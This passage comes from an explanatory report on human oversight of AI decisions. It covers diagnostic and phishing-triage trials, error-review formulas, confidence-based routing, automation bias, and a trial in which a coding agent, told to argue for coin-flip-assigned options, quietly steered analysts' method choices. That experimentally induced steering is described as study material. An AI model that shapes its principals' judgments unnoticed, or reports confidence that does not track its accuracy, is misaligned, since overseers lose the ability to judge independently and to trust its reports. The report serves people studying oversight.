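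Combining the AI's and radiologists' judgments could have improved accuracy slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 and the best statistical combination of AI and radiologist scored 0.88. Since real radiologists didn't combine the two that well, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

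### Newer clinical evidence

The radiology result is dated because CheXpert read only images and gave only probabilities, whereas a language model can read a written history and discuss it. But access to a language model doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

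Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported better results on the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part. One group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The other group saw the analysis first and scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors' scores with AI.

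Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to how they organised the collaboration, since the AI's own scores were similar in the two trials. This is plausible, but the trials used different doctors and graders, so the comparison is weaker than a single trial of both designs. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI, but fell in 12.

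A more recent model has produced larger gains. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 15 senior orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 59% of 40 cases correctly on their own and 83% after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy among 27 less senior doctors rose from 42% to 69%. The same doctors judged the same cases twice, so a second look may explain part of the rise. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports quite different results depending on the format of the model's advice. Standard answers raised doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points, with an interval from -1.8 to 11.8, so there may have been no gain.

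The gains look steadier when the AI draws attention to something a doctor might overlook. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, doctors who use AI generally miss fewer fractures and raise few extra false alarms.

It also helps if the person and the AI make different mistakes, but someone has to decide who is right when they disagree. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial AI with one emergency doctor on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, using CT scans as the reference. The two made partly different errors, and combining their findings caught more abnormalities but also produced more false alarms. Larger groups may manage disagreement better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*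 describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems were the most accurate, though only on written cases.

Little of this research tracks what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most researchers measured short-term performance on a task. These studies rarely checked whether a more accurate diagnosis helped the patient, as it ought to.

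### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft's trial of an AI agent for security teams looks like a clear success compared with most of these results. Employees report suspicious emails, most of them harmless, and analysts have to pick out the real phishing attempts, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. One worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. The third had the same order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

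The emails were real reports from Microsoft employees, 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created some false verdicts to see how analysts would respond to mistakes. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for speed and accuracy.

Analysts who knew about the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Their accuracy, which Bono measured with the F1 score, was 77% better, rising from 0.53 to 0.93. This doesn't mean that they got 77% more emails right, because F1 combines precision (the share of emails called malicious that really are) with recall (the share of malicious emails found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

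The analysts judged every email, but Bono calculated both figures as if they had seen only those the agent flagged, which is how the product normally works. The figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes. Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall on larger samples at about 80%. At that level, the gain in speed falls to about five times, or about three times if a fifth of the emails are malicious, and F1 is 0.77.

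Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and ran the trial. That doesn't invalidate a randomised trial, but the company chose the task, how to measure performance and which results to highlight. The trial didn't take place in a live security team, and an independent repeat in one would be more useful than another vendor study.

The trial shows augmentation but not complementarity, the stricter standard. The agent alone classified these emails perfectly, with an F1 of 1, while the pair scored 0.93 because analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. If the agent had 80% precision and recall, it would score 0.80 alone, and the pair would score slightly less, at 0.77. The analysts would remove some false alarms but also dismiss some real attacks.

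### Why phishing went better than radiology

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of comparison. Bono compared analysts with the agent to analysts without it, and by that standard most of the experiments in the meta-analyses are successes too. Bono also measured output per minute. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI advice made radiologists about 4% slower and no more accurate.

The analysts and the radiologists also did different work. Only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst working alone spends most of the day on harmless ones. The agent can set these harmless emails aside. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to this sorting and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The radiologists, however, had to give an answer on every case, and the AI's probability was one more thing to consider.

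The trial also tested review without the sorting. When analysts who saw the agent's verdicts went through the whole queue, they accepted 46% of the false "harmless" verdicts that Bono had planted, while analysts without the agent misjudged 17% of the same emails. But on emails that the agent had correctly cleared, analysts with its advice were right 86% of the time, compared with 65% for those without it. They also checked flagged emails no less carefully than the analysts without the agent. The type of evidence may help here, since an analyst can examine a suspicious link or attachment, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's 40% can often only look at the same X-ray again.

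If the insurer copied this arrangement, its assessors would check only the 200 claims a week that the AI recommends refusing. At five minutes each, this would take about 17 hours a week instead of 167, and the saving doesn't require the assessors to be more accurate than the AI. But they would never see claims that the AI wrongly paid, just as the analysts would never see phishing emails that the agent cleared.

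## When does a review step remove more errors than it adds?

A review step reduces errors when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. This is harder when the AI is rarely wrong, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil.

### The review formula

Call the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and their false override rate w. The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the AI's errors and adds new ones by changing a share w of its right answers. The error rate after review is therefore

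e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review it would be e. Review lowers it only if the errors caught, ec, outnumber the errors added, (1 − e)w, which is the same as

c/w > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. To remove more errors than they add, reviewers must be more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, by a factor greater than this number.

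Suppose the insurer buys a better AI, which gets 5% of claims wrong. The table shows what happens, on average, to 1,000 claims with two different reviewers, and then with the first reviewer and an even better AI.

| | AI's errors | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 5%, c = 40%, w = 1% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| e = 5%, c = 40%, w = 3% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| e = 1%, c = 40%, w = 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

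Both reviewers catch 40% of the AI's errors, but the first needlessly changes 1 in 100 correct files and the second about 1 in 33. The first is therefore 40 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and the second about 13 times. An AI with a 5% error rate gives 19 right answers for each wrong one, so a reviewer removes more errors than they add only if this ratio is above 19. The first reviewer helps, while the second leaves the insurer with more errors than it started with. A manager would struggle to tell the two apart by watching them work, because both rarely change a correct file.

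In the last row, the AI gives 99 right answers for each wrong one, and the reviewer who helped at higher error rates now adds more errors than they remove. This reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 2.4%. Even someone who caught all ten errors would barely reduce the total if they still changed 1% of the right answers, because they would add 9.9 new ones.

The formula also fits the earlier example, in which an assessor's review raised the number of errors in 2,000 claims from the AI's 200 to 300. The assessor could have corrected 40% of the AI's errors and still produced this result by changing 10% of its right answers to wrong ones.

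### What changes when the AI improves

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for AI models that revise answers. The share of wrong answers corrected must be more than 3 times the share of right answers spoiled when 75% of the original answers are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are. Reitich applies the idea to published results in which GPT-4 checked its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 had only nine errors to correct, and the drop means it spoiled at least eight right answers.

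In Reitich's own test, two small open models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 started with 84% right, corrected 32 answers, spoiled 114 and fell to 67%. Mistral started with 35% right, corrected 263, spoiled 10 and rose to 85%. The test does not isolate the effect of starting accuracy, because each model had a different helper and the two models also differed in the share of wrong answers they corrected and the share of right answers they spoiled.

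The reviewers' catch rate and false override rate would probably change at the insurer too, so it can't assume that last year's figures apply to this year's AI. The errors that remain in a better AI may be subtler, which lowers the catch rate. A reviewer who learns that the new system is good may also override it less, which lowers the false override rate.

Even when the person and the AI make mostly different mistakes, the AI may be right in most of their disagreements. Suppose the assessor alone would get 200 of the 1,000 claims wrong, including 20 of the AI's 50 errors. They would disagree on 210 claims, with the assessor right on 30 and the AI right on 180. If the assessor always insisted on their own answer, errors would rise from 50 to 200. To match the first reviewer in the table, the assessor would have to keep their own answer on 20 of the 30 claims they had right and accept the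 AI's answer on about 170 of the 180 they had wrong, without knowing which were which.

*Who Should Verify?* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation, in which review can affect the result only when exactly one of the AI and the reviewer is right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise finds that the gain from combining people and AI depends on how their errors are correlated. On a range of real forecasting tasks, current models didn't meet the conditions for a gain without special prompting, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

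### When some errors cost more

The formula can also weight errors by their cost. If the errors a reviewer catches cost K each on average, and the errors they add cost L, review reduces the total cost when

c/w > (1 − e)/e × L/K

Weighting errors by their cost can reverse the verdict on both reviewers. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a customer 4,000 euros and an overpayment costs the insurer 500. If the second reviewer catches 20 wrongful refusals and adds 28.5 overpayments, they prevent 80,000 euros of losses and cause 14,250, even though the number of errors rises. If the first reviewer catches 20 overpayments and adds 9.5 wrongful refusals, they prevent 10,000 euros of losses and cause 38,000. The insurer has to include customers' losses in this calculation, because a wrongful refusal saves it money.

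Agarwal and colleagues' model of radiologists similarly gives separate weights to false alarms and missed diseases.

### Routing

Reviewer time also matters. At five minutes a claim, the first reviewer would take about 83 hours to check all 1,000 claims and would remove a net 10.5 errors, or about one every eight hours.

Routing only the AI's least certain answers to a reviewer can leave fewer errors than reviewing everything. Suppose the AI gives a probability that each of its answers is right, and the 100 claims with the lowest probabilities contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the first reviewer checks only those 100, they catch 12 errors and spoil 0.7 right answers. That leaves 38.7 errors, slightly fewer than after a full review, and takes a tenth of the labour.

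Checking the other 900 claims would slightly increase the number of errors. They contain 20 errors and 880 right answers, or 44 right answers for each error, which is above this reviewer's ratio of 40. The 100 doubtful claims contain about 2.3 right answers for each error, so even the second reviewer is useful there. A full review by the second reviewer left 58.5 errors across all 1,000 claims, while a review of only the doubtful ones would leave 40.1.

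The best real-world evidence for routing comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to a system in which an AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read the scan. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

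The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious findings, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from routing. Every scan still had at least one human reader, whereas nobody at the insurer would look at the 900 high-confidence claims, so the 20 errors among them would remain however good the reviewer was.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for the main US food assistance programme. Even if the AI finds every error of the types it can detect, it never flags the other types. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

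### When the AI is confidently wrong

Routing by confidence requires the AI to give lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. An AI that is right on 95% of claims and gives every claim a probability of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help in choosing which claims to check.

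Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested rules for routing questions between GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and the best routing rule got 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule could have gained about nine points. The AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants were laypeople, and experts might have had more to add.

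Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. When the evidence was mixed in with irrelevant files, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. The automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong, and provisionally correcting for this lowers the figure to about 50%.

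Sánchez's original grades show how much a routing rule depends on the model. If a person checked every answer with a confidence below 90, they would review 37 of 118 answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, including 14 of its 23 errors. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, they would review only 5 of 123 answers, including 4 of its 26 errors, and the other 22 errors would go unchecked.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may be overconfident on another. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol typically gave a confidence of about 98 and was right about 80% of the time. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

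A buyer also can't assume that a new model will state its confidence accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was one of Google's most recent models.

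If the insurer's 100 least confident claims were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, they would contain five errors, and checking them would only reduce the total from 50 errors to 49. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) even describes a task on which three of six models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If the insurer sent such a model's least confident answers for review, the reviewer might see only right answers and could only introduce errors. The insurer can also select claims by other criteria, such as their size or a recommendation to refuse them. It should also send a few randomly chosen confident claims to a reviewer, because otherwise it will never find out which errors the confidence signal misses.

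### The "no free lunch" theorem

Another idea is to have the assessor and the AI each give a probability, then combine the two with a sensible rule such as averaging. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in every situation.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, with accuracy measured as the share of right answers. Two or more forecasters each give a calibrated probability. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or no, without any other information about the case or any record of how the forecasters' mistakes overlap. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster in any situation. They show that the only rules that meet even this weak standard follow the same forecaster every time, apart from ties at 50% and cases in which another forecaster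 is completely certain.

Their proof includes a method for building counterexamples. Here is one with 24 claims. The assessor and the AI each estimate the probability that a claim is valid, and the insurer pays if the average of the two estimates is above 50%.

| Claims | Truth | Assessor | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Invalid | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | Invalid | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | Valid | 40% | 100% | 70% |
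| 2 | Valid | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 7 | Valid | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 7 | Valid | 100% | 70% | 85% |

The assessor and the AI are both calibrated. The assessor gives five claims a 40% chance of being valid, and two of them are. It gives another ten a 70% chance, and seven of them are. On their own, the assessor and the AI each get five claims wrong. Averaging their forecasts leads to six errors, because it means paying all six invalid claims. Following whichever forecaster is more confident leads to the same six errors.

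The assessor's 70% is correct only as an average over ten claims. None of the three that the AI puts at 40% is valid. Someone with records of both forecasts and the outcomes could see this, and would pay only when the assessor or the AI was certain. That rule gets all 24 claims right, but it would fail badly where nobody is ever certain.

Peng and colleagues identify one form of collaboration that keeps the guarantee. One party makes all the decisions, and the other overrules it only when completely certain. A 95% probability of being right isn't enough, because the true probability may be much lower in cases where the two disagree. For example, the AI might decide every claim unless the assessor sees that the policy had expired before the storm. This brings the false override rate in the review formula to zero, so review can't add errors even if the AI is almost perfect. A reviewer who caught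 only one in ten of the AI's errors would still reduce the total. Real people are sometimes certain and wrong, however, so in practice the guarantee depends on how reliable their certainty is.

The theorem doesn't show that averaging usually does harm, or how common settings like the one in the table are. It also doesn't apply to a reviewer who opens the file and finds new evidence, because that reviewer does more than merge two numbers.

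### Learning to defer

Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration requires data on how the partners' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Learning to defer is one way to use such data. Developers train a routing model on past cases for which they have both the person's answer and the correct one. For each new case, the model estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and sends the case to that one. The AI's uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to send a claim to the assessor, because a claim that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the assessor.

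Most methods for routing cases to people assume that a person is equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method accounts for the person's performance on recent cases, and it outperformed standard methods, though only in tests with simulated experts. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods may also send people a disproportionate number of cases from rare categories. In its experiment with 226 participants, a lopsided mix led to worse decisions.

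Routing also has a limit that more training can't remove. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the routing model must be able to identify the cases on which each partner is better, and that it can't do this when the person relies on information the system doesn't have. For example, an assessor who knows about a burst water main would be the right person to decide the claim, but the router couldn't determine that from the file.

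## Why do reviewers pass wrong answers and overrule right ones?

The same reviewers often both miss an AI's errors and overrule its right answers. These problems can have several causes, such as too much trust in the AI, boredom, reluctance to revise a first impression, lack of time and fading skill. Experiments can separate the effects of some of these causes.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

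Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a medical AI breaks down during use. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

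Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have overruled many of its right answers. The share was between about 1 in 10, if they missed all its errors, and about 1 in 5, if they caught every one. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so 58% accuracy means they accepted about four in ten wrong answers.

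Some physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, which showed how accurate they were alone. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, but from the second block on, physicians with the AI's advice scored below that unaided level. The researchers had predicted that answering first would lead to higher accuracy, but in the last block the physicians who did so got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

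The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Few real systems go from 90% to zero in 40 cases. Each group had only 24 people and each block only ten sounds, so the harm from answering first may not be replicated. The failure to notice the decline is harder to dismiss, because a real malfunction would probably be subtler.

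### Automation bias

Automation bias can take two forms. One assessor reads the AI's recommendation to pay for a leaking roof and never opens the photographs. Another opens them, sees a dry ceiling, and decides that the AI must know something they don't. More time per file might help the first assessor but probably not the second, who has already seen the evidence. The physicians who answered first were in the second assessor's position.

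Training in AI is not enough to protect reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians trained in AI, who were free to ignore the advice a language model gave them. Those who received error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received flawed advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

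Expertise does not guarantee good review. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six is a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best assessor will be the best reviewer.

### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. When half the pictures contained one, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1 picture in 100 contained one, they missed 30%, largely because they gave up sooner.

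This is another reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as it improves, even if the remaining errors are no harder to spot. The size of the drop in a claims office is unknown, because reading a file differs from scanning a picture.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited wartime research on vigilance and wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers of automated factories and aircraft nevertheless gave operators the job of watching machines that seldom failed. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter similarly object to relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024).

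### Anchoring on the answer shown

An anchor is a number or opinion that people see early and then fail to move far enough away from. Suppose an assessor would have valued some water damage at 3,000 euros. If the AI suggests 1,800, the assessor may look for reasons to adjust that figure and settle on 2,200. The file will show that the assessor changed the AI's figure, but the customer still gets 800 euros less.

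The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices influenced both groups' valuations equally, even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted the influence, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features and their own professional judgement.

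### Anthropic's coin-flip trial

An AI agent can also give reasons for the answer it anchors reviewers to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Their participants were 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

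The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for farmers at a fictional cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the programme to all members or end it, and its threshold was a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%. It didn't say how to define productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each choice.

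| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to concede if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

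Over the four choices, analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%, because the coin would match an analyst's own preference half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect as 72 percentage points, which is how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. One interpretation is that the agent determined 72% of the choices. On the other 28%, analysts would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin agreed with them half the time, which adds the 14 points needed to reach 86%.

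Most analysts had probably not formed a view when the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the choices. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who did have a view often gave it up. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference first, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, then dropped two parts of it when the agent objected.

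A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but here the agent's direct influence was smaller. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it opposed one, a difference that could be due to chance. By then, the earlier choices of method had already done much to shape the recommendations, since each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on method alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

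Afterwards the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. In these explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident (71 out of 100) as those who resisted at least once (73).

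The 15% figure means that a well-argued explanation signed by an expert is poor evidence that the expert reached the conclusion independently. It doesn't prove that the analysts were deceiving anyone, or themselves. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people persuaded by a colleague often give the argument without mentioning the colleague. Most analysts also remembered accurately what they had chosen.

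### Why a leaning is not an error

Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting an AI's wrong answer. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, that definition requires a right answer, and the cooperative's choices didn't have one. It wasn't a mistake for an analyst to follow the agent's suggestion and measure yield per hectare, so the catch rate is meaningless here.

The influence can still matter a great deal. Suppose a storm ruins a ten-year-old carpet, and the insurer's policy promises its "fair value". An assessor could reasonably use the price of a similar used carpet, 300 euros, or the price of a new one minus wear, 450 euros. If the AI favours the used price and assessors go along with it, customers receive 150,000 euros less over 1,000 such claims, and someone checking any single file would find nothing wrong. Someone in the company ought to choose the method openly, but in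 practice the company may end up using whichever method the AI favours.

Assessors working without AI would probably disagree about carpets, which would show a manager that the policy was unclear. If they all use the same AI, that disagreement can disappear. The agent in the trial took sides assigned by coin toss, but ordinary agents also favor some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned sides, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies or research teams use the same model, their agreement may look like independent confirmation when it mostly reflects that model's tendencies.

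The trial doesn't show how far people follow an agent that hasn't been told to argue for a side. It used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

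### What the agent improved

The trial doesn't support keeping agents away from experts. Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI, and blind graders found that six of their analyses had flaws of method or code serious enough to invalidate the results, compared with three of the 50 analyses done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in flaws, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so, and they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. With so few people, the true rate of serious flaws among analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The agent still probably prevented some coding mistakes, as one would expect of a good coding agent.

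The tool probably both made the analyses more correct and took over choices that had no correct answer. An organisation that counts mistakes would notice only the improvement. To detect the effect on those choices, it would have to compare what people choose with and without the agent's suggestion.

### Rejecting good advice

Although people often defer to AI, Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave it too little weight, and analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial rejected 12% of the agent's correct verdicts of "malicious". *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* offers an explanation. Doctors often dismiss accurate advice that conflicts with their first impression and accept wrong advice that matches it. On this account, reviewers compare the AI's answer with what they already believe and stop checking once the two agree.

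An assessor who suspects that most storm claims are exaggerated would uphold the AI's wrongful refusals and overturn its correct decisions to pay. Their override rate might look normal unless the insurer counted overridden refusals and overridden payments separately.

This doesn't completely fit the coin-flip trial, in which analysts who had already stated a view gave it up in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. That may be because the agent gave arguments, while the radiologists' AI gave only a probability, and because the analysts could accept the agent's choice without being wrong. People may also hold on to a diagnosis more firmly than a choice of statistical method because they feel responsible for the diagnosis. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so neither study is a sound basis for predicting whether a given insurer's assessors will trust the AI too much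 or too little.

### Fairness and the "AI" label

Reviewers can adopt an AI's bias, though organisations often expect them to stop it from discriminating. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of their choices. The participants weren't hiring for real jobs, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may check the recommendations more carefully.

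Who reviewers think produced the advice can also affect their decisions. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment with education experts who graded student work. Every expert received the same recommended grades, but the researchers told some that an AI had produced them and others that a person had. The fairness gap in the grading was 22% larger among experts told the grades came from an AI, according to *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the experiment (Parker, 2026).

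Parker's explanation is that experts corrected a harsh grade more when they thought it came from a machine and respected it more when they thought it came from a colleague. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which is about experts missing the AI's errors, so the explanation deserves less confidence than the basic result, which is that the label alone changed how experts treated identical advice. For the insurer, two customers with the same claim and the same recommendation could therefore get different outcomes depending on whether the assessor's screen labels the recommendation as coming from software.

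### Time pressure

Duke Health's *Comment* on an article about medical AI lists time to assess the system's output as one condition for effective oversight. Many review jobs don't provide that time, and the workload often puts reviewers at a disadvantage when they disagree with the system.

Suppose an assessor can approve a recommendation in one minute but needs ten to override it, because the software requires written reasons. Approving all 2,000 claims takes about 33 hours. If the AI gets 200 wrong and the assessors override every one, the week's work takes about 63 hours. An insurer that staffs the job for 33 hours leaves no time for overrides, so even conscientious assessors will let errors through.

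Giving reviewers more time wouldn't eliminate automation bias. The physicians in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still followed an AI that was wrong every time. Time pressure probably makes the bias worse in ordinary work.

The consequences can be far worse than a bad insurance decision. In 2026, a strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

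### Loss of skill

The other half of Bainbridge's argument is about how automation affects operators' skills over the years. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, but they have had little practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge added that operators of the time relied on skills they had learned by hand, and that the next generation might not have them. She noted the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

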